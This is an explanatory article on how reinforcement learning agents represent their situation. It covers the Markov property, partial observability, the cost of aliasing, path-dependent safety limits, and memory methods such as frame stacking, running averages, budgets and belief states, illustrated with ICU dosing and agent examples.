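# What agents lose when their state representation leaves out how the situation evolved

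## History, observation and state

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, takes an action and gets a response from its surroundings. Over many rounds, it learns which actions tend to turn out well. Before each action, it needs a description of its situation. Designers largely decide what that description includes, and they often include only what is true at the moment.

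Suppose two patients in intensive care both have a mean arterial pressure of 62 millimetres of mercury, which is a little low. Three hours ago the first patient's pressure was 85, and it has dropped at every reading since. The second patient's was 48, and it has been climbing since a nurse started a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A doctor would probably start the drug for the first patient and hold or begin to lower the dose for the second. An agent that receives only the current pressure cannot treat the two differently, so its choice is likely to be wrong for at least one of them.

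The hospital's records contained the earlier readings, but the agent couldn't use them because someone had decided that it would work only from the current one. A driving agent that works from a single camera frame can have the same problem, because a cyclist who is braking can look identical to one who is speeding up. So can a language model partway through a long task, once the text it works from no longer contains an instruction that the user gave an hour earlier.

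### From history to state

Some notation helps. Time runs in steps, numbered $t = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. At step $t$ the agent receives an *observation* $o_t$, which is whatever its sensors or records deliver at that moment and may leave out relevant facts. It then takes an action $a_t$. The *history* is the full sequence up to now:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) uses this definition for hospital stays. The observations are hourly values such as heart rate, urine output, creatinine and reported pain, and the actions are the hourly doses of four kinds of sedative and painkiller. Some authors also include rewards in the sequence, as the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) does.

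A *reward* $r_t$ is a number that scores what happened after an action. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, work through the example of sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ dysfunction. Every four hours their agent decides how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor to give. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less:

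$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The action with the highest immediate reward does not always lead to the highest return. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage. The drone gets the most immediate reward by hovering over a dense cluster of users, but if its battery is low, leaving to recharge may give a higher return over the whole mission.

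A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the whole history and gives a probability for each possible action, $\pi(a \mid h_t)$. The *value* of a policy is its average return, and the value of a situation is the average return from there onwards.

Designers rarely give a policy the raw history. They first use a function $f$ to reduce it to a *state representation*, $s_t = f(h_t)$, and the policy chooses an action from $s_t$. The crudest state representation is the *snapshot*, which keeps only the current observation $o_t$. There are many options between a snapshot and the full history, and it is often unclear which one a problem needs. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of predicting how a patient will respond to a vasopressor, which might require only the last dose, the total over the stay, or every single dose. They conclude that the choice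 depends on the clinical problem.

### The Markov property

A state representation is good enough when the rest of the history has nothing left to add. The formal version of this is the *Markov property*:

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid h_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The left side is the best possible prediction from the full history, and the right side is the prediction from the state alone. The two must agree for every history and every action, so whenever $f$ assigns two histories the same state, the same action must lead to the same probabilities for what comes next. A state that contains only the pressure fails this test for the two patients, because if nobody changes the treatment, the first patient's pressure will probably be lower in an hour and the second's higher.

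The Markov property is a property of $f$, the function that maps history to state, rather than of the world. For a swinging pendulum, the angle together with the speed and direction of the swing is a Markov state, but the angle alone is not, because the pendulum passes through the same angle in both directions. The physics is the same whichever state is used. The full history trivially has the Markov property.

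When the Markov property holds, the agent faces a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and the discount factor $\gamma$. Much of the appeal of MDPs is that the agent can ignore the past without losing reward. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) proves, for a general class of state spaces with finitely many actions and bounded rewards, that some policy using only the current state does as well as the best policy using the whole history. If the Markov property fails, this guarantee no longer holds, and a policy that uses the history may collect more reward than any policy that does not.

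Often the agent never observes the state that drives events. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the underlying process is an MDP, but its state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. For example, a patient's true physiological condition is hidden, and blood pressure and laboratory results are indirect evidence of it. Shi and colleagues explain why such observations are not Markov. An earlier reading carries information about the patient's condition at that time, which influenced the current condition and, through it, the next reading. The current reading reveals the condition only partially, so the earlier one can still help predict the next. For the same reason, adding a fixed number of past readings to the state does not in general solve the problem. It does when the future depends only on the last few steps, an easier case called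 a high-order MDP.

The standard toy example is a tiger behind one of two doors. In the version in Shi's (2025) survey, *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is 10 for opening the empty door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which points to the wrong door 15% of the time. After one sound from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so the agent should listen again. After a second sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to about 97%, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to about +6.7. But if the agent's state is just the latest sound, it is in the same state after the second sound as after the first, a problem called *aliasing*, and it never reaches a state where opening a door is worthwhile. The 97% is part of a *belief state*,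 the probability of each hidden state given the history, which is one of several ways to retain information about the past.

### An assumption that mostly goes unchecked

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the state representation is sufficient. Shi writes that most algorithms use the MDP model, and that methods for testing its assumptions "remain underexplored" after decades of research. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, says that algorithms "overwhelmingly" assume the current observation is enough, and that the field has no standard tools for detecting when it is not.

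The failure is also hard to notice. As Mysore points out, an agent that does badly because its observations lack something gets the same poor scores as one whose rewards are too sparse or whose neural network fits badly. The learning algorithm treats whatever $f$ produces as the state and computes a policy without raising an error.

Medical researchers often assume an MDP even when they know the assumption is false. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that most applications make this assumption, although the patient's true state is often not directly observable. *medR* (2026) describes the patient as a POMDP, then approximates this as an MDP to keep the computation tractable, adding the time since the last observation to the state. The agent can then tell how old a reading is, but not whether the value was rising or falling. Romero-Hernández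 and Camara reviewed earlier work on sedation in intensive care and found no study that modelled how past observations relate to the patient's current state.

An experiment by Gottesman and colleagues suggests how much a learned policy can depend on $f$. They took the records of 19,275 sepsis patients and used k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, to sort patients' current measurements into 100 groups. They used the group as the state and learned a treatment policy from it. Then they repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies picked the same treatment as the original, out of 25 options, only about 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to about 14%. All of these representations were snapshots, so this is evidence about the choice of $f$ in general and not about missing history in particular. Still, it is hard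 to see how a doctor could trust any one of those policies without an independent reason to trust its state.

### What serves as the state in three kinds of system

In hospital data, the state is typically one row of a table. *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, for example, divides each patient's record, from 24 hours before the diagnosis of sepsis to 48 hours after onset, into four-hour windows and uses 47 numbers describing each window as the MDP state. Even the full sequence of rows would be an incomplete history. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that clinicians' behaviour affects what gets recorded, and that an entry for a treatment may show only that it was ordered, not that it was given.

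Driving software has two main designs. In the modular design, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, a perception module turns sensor data into detected objects with estimated positions and velocities, and later modules plan from those. The velocities contain a little history, since measuring speed with ordinary cameras takes at least two frames. In an end-to-end design, jointly trained networks go from the sensors to the driving plan, and the designers decide how far back the input reaches. The policy in *AutoE2E* (2026) receives map data, images from six cameras taken every half second from 3.5 seconds ago to the present, and 6.4 seconds of the car's own motion at ten readings per second. The images would not show a pedestrian who stepped behind a parked van five seconds ago and is still hidden.

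For a language-model agent, which carries out a task over many steps with software tools, the state is text. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the mechanism. A function writes the history as a string, for example a system prompt (the standing instructions) followed by a transcript of past actions and observations. The model continues the string, and a parser extracts an action from the continuation. This state is close to the full history as long as the transcript fits into the *context window*, the text the model can take into account at once. *AgentOCR* (2026) notes that long tasks and wordy tool outputs make this harder. *BiPACE* (2026) builds each prompt from the current observation and a history that may already be a summary, which makes runs of more than 50 steps possible. The summary is then part of $f$, and the state lacks whatever the summary omits.

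The hidden state behind such a task can be too large to fit in a context window. For an agent that works in a company's digital workspace, *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) defines the true state as the contents of perhaps millions of files, together with service configurations and system logs. The agent also lacks access to some of this state.

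### Why compress at all

The full history is always a Markov state, but one problem with using it is the amount of data required. In the sepsis example, with 100 groups of measurements and 25 treatments, there are $100 \times 25 \times 100 = 250{,}000$ possible histories after a single treatment decision, about thirteen times the number of patients. After two decisions there are 625 million. Real patients cluster in a small part of that space, but a record can run to 20 steps, and well before the end almost every patient has a unique history. At that stage, an agent that treats each history as a separate state can apply almost nothing it learned from one patient to another. A neural network that reads the whole sequence can generalise across similar histories, but it still has to learn from the data which differences matter.

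Limits on computation and memory also favor a compact state. The search for a good policy is much smaller when the policy depends only on such a state, which is the practical benefit Shi draws from the MDP assumption. A history grows with every step, but the computer in a car has a fixed capacity and must make each decision on time.

A compact state that predicts well can still be bad for choosing treatments because, as Zhao warns, it may leave out facts that change how a patient responds to them. For example, a network trained to forecast the next blood pressure reading can score well on average while dropping a detail that matters only for the few patients who get a particular drug.

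How much of the past to keep is partly an empirical question. Shi reports one test using eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. Each step is an hour, the observation contains average blood glucose, calories eaten and exercise, and the agent picks one of four insulin levels. Two statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the latest one, two or three hours form a Markov state, but did not reject it for four. The estimated return of the learned policy was −90.8 with one hour in the state, −57.5 with two and −52.6 with four, the best of the ten lengths tried. With nine hours it fell to −65.1. Shi's general argument against making the state too long is that irrelevant past readings add variance when data are limited.

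Six patients is a small sample, and the scores from two hours upwards vary irregularly (three hours did worse than two), so four hours may not be the true optimum. The jump from one hour to two is less likely to be noise, because it is more than twice as large as the spread among the longer states, and two hours is the shortest state from which an agent can tell whether glucose is rising or falling.

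## How different situations become the same state, and what it costs

Merging two histories into one state, $f(h) = f(h')$, does no harm if both require the same action. If they require different actions, the result is aliasing. More training data won't fix aliasing, because the policy never receives the information that distinguishes the two histories.

### One reading, two kinds of patient

In a hypothetical ward, every patient's mean arterial pressure is 65. The pressure is falling in a fraction $q$ of the patients, and the rest are recovering. The agent decides once per patient whether to give a vasopressor. Withholding the drug from a patient whose pressure is falling causes 10 units of harm, and giving it to a recovering patient causes 2. Correct choices cause no harm.

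A policy that sees only the 65 must treat all the patients alike. Giving everyone the drug costs $2(1-q)$ per patient on average, because it harms only the recovering ones. Withholding it from everyone costs $10q$. Treating everyone is cheaper when

$$2(1-q) < 10q, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The average cost per patient in two such wards is:

| Share of patients falling | Treat everyone | Treat nobody | Follow a trend that is right 90% of the time | Follow a trend that is always right |
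|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0 |

In the first ward, the best snapshot policy treats everyone and loses an average of 1.4 per patient, all of it borne by the recovering patients. In the second, it treats nobody and loses a smaller average of 1.0, but the whole loss falls on the deteriorating minority, at 10 each. Both policies make *trend-blind errors*, which are wrong decisions made because the state lacks the direction, speed or course of a change, or because the agent ignores that information.

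Even a rough estimate of the trend removes most of the loss. Suppose comparing the current reading with an earlier one correctly identifies 90% of falling patients and 90% of recovering ones. Of 100 patients in the first ward, 30 are falling and 70 are recovering. The agent treats 27 of the falling patients and misses 3, for a loss of 30. It also treats 7 of the recovering patients, for a loss of 14. The total loss is 44, or 0.44 per patient, less than a third of the loss under the snapshot policy.

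The best snapshot policy also depends on the mix of patients. If a hospital tunes its policy in the first ward and uses it in the second, the agent will keep treating everyone and lose 1.8 per patient when it could have lost 1.0. A policy based on the true direction makes the right choice in both wards.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general result of this kind. The proof considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation and has the agent bet on what will happen next. For example, the bet might be on whether the pressure will be lower in an hour if nobody changes the treatment. Say the probability is 80% for a falling patient and 20% for a recovering one. An agent that knows the direction wins 80% of its bets. An agent whose memory is the same for both patients has to bet the same way on both, or with the same odds, so it wins 50% on average whatever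 it does. It loses 37.5% of the success it could have had. In general, if the two probabilities lie at least $m$ above and below one half, the average relative loss is at least

$$\frac{2m}{1+2m}$$

multiplied by the share of cases in which the agent's memory merges such a pair. It follows that an agent with a smaller loss than this must be keeping at least some of those histories apart. But the theorem covers only distinctions that the bets depend on, as Nayebi points out. An agent can do well on a benchmark where trends don't matter without keeping track of any trends.

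### What a snapshot can lose

In the ward example, the state left out the direction of a change. A state can also leave out how fast the change happened. A pressure of 65 that was 95 twenty minutes ago is far more alarming than one that was 70 six hours ago, although both are falling.

State representations also often leave out accumulated quantities. Two patients may report the same pain even though one has taken a single gram of paracetamol since yesterday and the other has taken four, the usual daily maximum for an adult.

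A snapshot may also omit what the agent has already tried and what happened as a result. A programming agent that sees a failing test might be looking at the problem for the first time, or it might have already tried the obvious fix twice. If the failed attempts left no trace in the code, the agent will probably try the same fix again.

An agent may also need to know how old a reading is. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a machine that wears out in stages. The operator can learn its condition only by stopping it for an inspection, which costs money. To decide well, the operator needs to know the machine's condition after the last inspection and how long ago that was. If the state records only the condition, a machine that passed inspection yesterday looks the same as one that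 passed a year ago. If observations arrive late, the state also needs to include the actions taken since each observation was made. For instance, a doctor reading a four-hour-old blood result needs to know which drugs the patient has had since.

A state can also leave out instructions and commitments that are still in force. Suppose a user asks an assistant in the morning to show her every email to a client before sending it. When the assistant finishes a draft that afternoon, neither the draft nor the mail program contains her request.

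Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. An agent that doesn't know whether the pressure is rising or falling can take another reading, if the patient can wait, and two readings are often enough to show the direction. But further readings won't show how much paracetamol the patient has had, and inspecting the mail program won't reveal the morning's request. An instruction can be any number of steps old, so a record of only the last few steps may not include it.

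### How much worse a policy without memory can be

The ward needed only one decision per patient. When an agent makes a series of decisions, one error can lead to the next, and the losses can be much larger. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) demonstrates this with an environment that has two actions and two situations, which look identical to the agent. A different action is right in each situation. The right action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other situation. The wrong action gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

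Let $R = 1$ and the discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that can see which situation it is in earns 1 at every step, for a return of $R/(1-\gamma) = 10$. Researchers call a policy that works from a snapshot *memoryless*. Here the observation never changes, so a memoryless policy without any randomness always takes the same action. At best, that action is right the first time and wrong ever after:

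$$R - \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma} = 1 - 9 = -8$$

The gap between the two is $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, which is 18 here. Singh and colleagues stress that it grows without limit as $R$ grows, but a larger $R$ scales up every return in the problem, so the gap is more informative as a share of the possible range. Returns here lie between −10 and +10, so the fixed policy falls short by 90% of the range. That share equals $\gamma$, so it approaches 100% as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

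Flipping a coin at every step has an expected return of 0, which is much better than −8. The coin adds no information, but it stops the agent from repeating the wrong action forever. Even odds are not always best. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example with three hidden states and no observations, where the best policy with fixed odds takes one of its two actions about 39% of the time.

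Randomising would not have helped in the ward. Treating each patient with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $p \cdot 2(1-q) + (1-p) \cdot 10q$. This is a weighted average of the two fixed policies' costs, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. Randomising can only help when the agent's current action affects which situation it will face later.

Alternating between the two actions does better than the coin. At worst the first action is wrong and all the later ones are right, for a return of $-1 + 9 = 8$. But alternating takes one bit of memory, because the agent has to remember its last action or count its steps. In another of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent with a clock needs no other memory. The agent moves along a row of cells. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves it forward, while the other gives a reward of $-1$ and sends it back to the start. Each cell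 has one of two appearances, but these don't reliably indicate the right action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best fixed rule from appearance to action earns about 4.0, and randomising barely improves on that. An agent that follows a timetable of actions earns the full 10 without looking at the cells.

Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, cite benchmark results to support their doubt that randomising helps in general, and they prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety matter. A hospital, for example, would be unlikely to accept a policy that decided at random whether to give a vasopressor, even if randomising raised the average return.

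Finding the best memoryless policy is also difficult. In an MDP, an algorithm can improve the action in each state separately. This no longer works with aliased states, because changing the policy at one step changes which hidden situations produce the same observation at later steps. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite proofs that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. There may not even be a memoryless policy that maximizes the value of every observation. Singh and colleagues construct an environment with a single choice, in which raising the probability of one action increases the value of one observation and lowers the value of another.

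When a learning algorithm treats aliased observations as Markov states, the errors can spread to observations that were never ambiguous. In another example from Singh and colleagues, two distinct starting points lead, without reward, to midpoints that look alike. From the first starting point, the agent always receives a reward of 2 just after the midpoint, and from the second it does not. TD(0), a standard learning method, estimates an observation's value from the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next observation. It therefore assigns the two starting points the same value, although the agent can tell them apart and one is clearly better.

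The learned values also depend on how the data was collected. In an MDP, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to the same values under any data-gathering policy that tries every action in every state often enough. Sinha and Mahajan show that this is no longer true when the state is not Markov. The policy then influences how often each hidden situation lies behind a given state, so the values an agent learns from hospital records can reflect the doctors' past habits as well as the drugs' effects.

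### Putting a number on the loss

Singh's example was built to be bad. Subramanian and colleagues derive an upper limit on how bad a particular state representation can be. They call a summary of the history an *information state* if it meets a slightly weaker form of the Markov property. The summary must predict the expected reward and its own next value, but it need not predict the reward's full distribution or everything the agent will observe. A household robot's summary can leave out what is on the television if the picture affects neither the reward nor the rest of the summary.

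Most summaries meet these conditions only approximately. The *reward error* $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference, over all histories and actions, between the expected reward computed from the summary and the one computed from the full history. The *prediction error* $\delta$ is the largest distance, over the same histories and actions, between the two predictions of the summary's next value. One way to measure that distance is to add up the differences in probability. For example, if a rise and a fall each have probability 0.5 given the summary, but 0.8 and 0.2 given the full history, the distance is $|0.5 - 0.8| + |0.5 - 0.2| = 0.6$. Because $\delta$ is a maximum, it is large for a summary that predicts well on average but badly for a few unusual patients.

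Let $J^*$ be the return of the best policy that uses the full history, and $J$ the return of the policy computed from the summary. In the form that Sinha and Mahajan present, the limit is

$$J^* - J \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl[\,\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho(V)\,\bigr]$$

With this measure of distance, $\rho(V)$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values that the summary's own model assigns to any state. It appears because a wrong prediction matters more when some of the possible next states are much better than others. At each step, the estimated return can be off by up to $\varepsilon$ because of the reward and up to $\gamma\delta\rho(V)$ because of the predicted next state. Summing the discounted errors over all future steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 is there because the summary's estimate may be too low for the best plan and too high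 for the plan the agent chooses, each by the full amount.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, so that no return can exceed 10, and that the values of the states span a range of 4, so that $\rho(V) = 2$. Take a summary that includes the trend and has small errors, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The policy computed from it loses at most

$$20 \times (0.005 + 0.9 \times 0.01 \times 2) = 0.46,$$

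or less than 5% of the maximum return. The prediction error accounts for 0.36 of this. Now take a snapshot with the prediction error of 0.6 from above. Even with no reward error, the limit is $20 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 2 = 21.6$, more than twice the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

So the bound can show that a summary is good, but not that a bad one does harm. Yang (2023), in the MIT thesis *Discrete Approximate Information States in Partially Observable Environments*, adds that it is unclear whether such bounds are tight, or whether learning methods based on them perform well in practice.

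Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a lower bound on the loss of any policy with a given amount of memory, which shows that some loss is unavoidable. The bound depends on how much worse a wrong action is than the right one, how often the agent gets into situations where the right action depends on the past, and how much doubt about that action remains after the agent has used both its memory and the current observation.

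In one of Kutay and colleagues' examples, a tracker must name the position of an object moving at random around a ring. At some steps a beacon shows where the object is, and at the others a sensor shows only how far it has just moved. Suppose the ring has 16 positions, the beacon works at one step in five after the start, each correct answer earns 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A tracker with the full history is always right and has a return of 10. By their formula, a tracker without memory loses 6.75 of those 10 points. Two bits of memory reduce the loss to 5.4, and four bits, enough to store any of the 16 positions, eliminate it. Unlike the agent in the ward, which observed the level but not the change, the tracker often observes only the change.

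### Rules about the whole path

An agent can't check some safety rules against the present alone, because whether its next action breaks them depends on what came before. A hospital may allow no more than four grams of a drug in 24 hours. A company may let its purchasing agent spend up to $500 on a task, or require an agent to ask before it deletes anything.

*SCPO* (2023) illustrates this with a ten-step episode in which the total cost must not exceed 5. In its example, the agent reaches the limit at step five and has to switch to the safe action. If the state leaves out the total cost so far, the agent has to guess when to switch.

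Randomising is a poor substitute for seeing the running total. Suppose an agent has ten chances to take a risky action, each use adds 1 to the total, and the total must not exceed 5. If the agent takes the action with probability 50%, the total averages 5 but exceeds the limit in about 38% of episodes. If it lowers the probability to 20%, the total exceeds the limit in fewer than 1% of episodes but averages only 2. An agent that sees the total can take the risky action five times and then stop.

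Whether the coin-flipping agent counts as safe depends on how the designer writes the rule. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several versions from earlier research. Some limit the expected cost, and the agent would satisfy such a limit. Others, called anytime constraints, must hold with certainty at every step. For a dose limit, a doctor surely means the second kind, since giving other patients less than the maximum does not help a patient who receives an overdose.

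The same problem arises when a rule limits the chance that something will *ever* go wrong. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that a policy satisfying such a rule must in general depend on the history, because the rule applies to the entire trajectory. In experiments, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) compares policies given a learned summary of the history with a conventional policy that sees only the current state. The conventional policy could not fully comply with a history-dependent safety rule.

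Suppose an agent must ask the user before deleting a folder, but its state contains only the current contents of the disk. The disk looks the same before and after the user gives permission. A policy that always asks when it sees this disk will ask again after every answer and never delete the folder, while a policy that deletes will do so without permission. To follow the rule, the agent has to remember whether it asked, what the user answered, and which folder the answer was about.

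People who supervise agents can make the same mistake. A manager who approves payments one at a time, each under $100, may not notice when their total exceeds the budget.

In the bound, path-dependent rules usually appear as reward error. If exceeding the dose limit carries a penalty of 100, the expected reward for giving another gram is near zero or near −100, depending on the total so far, but the snapshot is the same in both cases. *Sauté RL* (2022) adds the remaining allowance to the state, which lets the agent check the rule at every step.

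### When a snapshot is enough

A snapshot is enough when the current observation contains everything relevant. Chess comes close, because the board shows almost all a player needs. One exception is whether the king has moved, since a king that has moved may not castle.

A snapshot can also be enough when it lacks the Markov property, because the past may help predict what comes next without changing which action is best. If the two patients' pressure were 40, both would need the drug, whether their pressure was falling or recovering. The trend would improve a forecast of the next reading but wouldn't change the decision. So aliasing in the ward leads to worse decisions only over the range of readings where the direction determines the treatment. Kutay and colleagues' result likewise implies that where the current observation alone determines the right action, their minimum loss is zero and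 the agent needs no memory.

A better sensor can sometimes replace memory. For example, a driving agent with a radar that measures speed directly doesn't have to work out speed from two camera frames.

Memoryless policies often do much better than the worst cases suggest. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that they can perform fairly well in many partially observable problems, although basic Q-learning often performs poorly there. A bad result with snapshots may therefore be due to the learning algorithm rather than the state. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a large benchmark in which one optimisation method found memoryless policies within 20% of the best possible return in 60% of the problems.

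The policies fell further short in the other 40% of the problems, and an average return doesn't show who bears the loss. In a ward where only 1% of the patients are getting worse, the best snapshot policy treats nobody. It loses just 0.1 per patient on average, but it makes the wrong decision for every patient who is getting worse.

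## Ways of carrying the past into the state

To avoid aliasing, a state has to preserve whatever separates histories that need different actions. Designers can decide by hand what to preserve, derive it from a model of the hidden situation, or train a network to find it. Most methods work step by step, so the agent never has to reread the whole history. They compute each state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation:

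$$s_t = g(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The methods differ in the update function $g$, and so in what they lose.

### Stacking recent observations

The simplest method is to give the policy the last $k$ observations instead of one. Each new observation replaces the oldest. Designers can store the last few actions in the same way.

Mnih and colleagues used stacking in 2015 for agents that learned to play Atari video games. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. Researchers usually assume that four consecutive frames show the agent everything it needs, as Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*.

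A stack of the last $k$ observations loses everything older. A standard test of this is the T-maze, in which a sign at the start of a corridor shows the agent which way to turn at the far end, and nothing along the way repeats it. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025) point out in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* that the stack therefore has to be as long as the corridor. An agent with a shorter stack can only guess which way to turn.

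Long stacks have the same drawback as full histories, in that each added observation multiplies the number of possible sequences. A neural network doesn't have to learn a separate value for each sequence, but its input layer grows with the stack. When Eberhard and colleagues gave a standard learning algorithm stacks as long as the corridor, it had trouble learning the longer mazes.

### Trend features and running averages

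Designers can instead compute a few numbers that describe the past. Suppose the two patients whose pressure is now 62 had hourly readings of 85, 77, 70 and 62 for the first and 48, 53, 57 and 62 for the second. A straight line fitted to each series has a slope of −7.6 per hour for the first patient and +4.6 for the second. Including the slope in the state along with the current reading is enough to tell them apart.

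Each feature preserves only one aspect of the past. A patient with readings of 70, 50, 50, 70 has a slope of zero and a current pressure of 70, just like a patient who has stayed at 70. Adding the lowest recent value would distinguish them. Other common features are the maximum, the total dose and the time since the last measurement. But the designer has to know in advance which features matter. Tao and colleagues note that many designers deal with missing information this way, and that the features have to be engineered again for each new environment.

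A running average needs less tailoring. It moves part of the way towards each new observation:

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, o_t, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

Eberhard and colleagues call this running average a *memory trace*. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the newest reading has a weight of 10% and the reading from ten steps ago has a weight of 3.5%. The average alone doesn't show whether readings are rising or falling, but an agent can compare it with the current reading. If the pressure is 62 and its running average is 72, the pressure has probably been falling.

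In one experiment, a marker moves at random along a line of 1,001 positions. A sensor reports which of 11 zones it is in, but half the time the report is random. The task is to predict future reward. A trace needs 11 learned weights, while a full window of $m$ reports needs $11^m$. The trace also had a clearly lower error. In long T-mazes, an agent with a trace and the current observation did better than one with a stack of recent observations.

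Eberhard and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no two finite histories produce the same trace, so in principle a trace loses nothing. But old differences become too small to use in practice. If two histories agree on the last 50 observations, their traces with $\lambda = 0.9$ differ by at most 0.007. To use that difference, a policy would need to respond very differently to almost identical inputs, which is hard to learn, so a state can have the Markov property and still be of little use to a learning algorithm.

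The best $\lambda$ depends on the problem. If the sensor is often wrong and the hidden condition rarely changes, a slow average is better because it cancels out errors. If the condition changes often, old readings are misleading and the average should drop them quickly.

### Running totals

For a cumulative limit, the most useful number is how much of the allowance is left. *Sauté RL* starts each episode with the full budget $d$ and subtracts each cost as it occurs. In the undiscounted form that the experiments use,

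$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \ell(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of the latest step. The policy sees $z_t$ alongside the ordinary state, and the agent pays a large penalty at every step on which $z_t$ is below zero. If the ordinary state is Markov, the enlarged one is too, so standard algorithms work on it unchanged. The budget is just a starting value, so it can also change after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets.

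The experiments also tested agents that still incurred the penalty but couldn't see the remaining budget. When balancing a double pendulum, such an agent left much of the budget unused and performed far worse. On a simpler pendulum task, hiding the budget did little harm. All the test episodes for that task began from nearly the same position, so the agent had used about the same amount of budget by any given step. A test with such similar starting positions can easily fail to show that an agent needs a running total.

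A total does not show when each amount was added. To enforce a limit of four grams of paracetamol in *any* 24 hours, the agent must know which doses are about to become more than 24 hours old. With hourly steps, that could take 24 numbers rather than one. Each additional limit also needs its own total, which enlarges the state and could slow learning.

The method also doesn't prevent violations while the agent is still learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) addresses this by adjusting the starting budget during training.

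### The belief update

The methods so far summarise what the agent observed. A belief state instead summarises what the observations imply about the hidden situation. It requires a model with two parts. $T(x \mid x', a)$ is the probability that the hidden situation changes from $x'$ to $x$ after action $a$, and $O(o \mid x)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in situation $x$. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, write the update as

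$$b_t(x) = \frac{O(o_t \mid x) \sum_{x'} T(x \mid x', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(x')}{\sum_{z} O(o_t \mid z) \sum_{x'} T(z \mid x', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(x')}$$

The sum over $x'$ moves the old belief forward in time. Multiplying by $O(o_t \mid x)$ gives more weight to the situations that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a patient is either worsening or recovering, with a probability of 0.5 each, and the condition does not switch. The pressure drops between readings with probability 0.8 if the patient is worsening and 0.3 if recovering. After one drop, the probability of worsening is

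$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.73$$

A second drop raises it to 0.88. If the next reading shows no drop, it falls back to 0.67.

The agent can act on this number directly. In the ward example, where the penalty was 10 for a missed treatment and 2 for an unnecessary one, treating was the better choice whenever the probability of worsening was above 1/6. After one reading without a drop, the probability is 0.22, so the agent should still treat. After two, it is 0.08, so the agent should withhold the drug.

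As long as the condition can't switch, the order of the readings doesn't matter. Two drops followed by no drop give a belief of 0.67, as does the reverse order. If the condition has a 10% chance of switching between readings, the first order gives 0.50 and the second 0.73, because recent readings are better evidence of the present condition. The belief update discounts old evidence at the rate implied by the model, whereas someone has to choose $\lambda$ for a running average.

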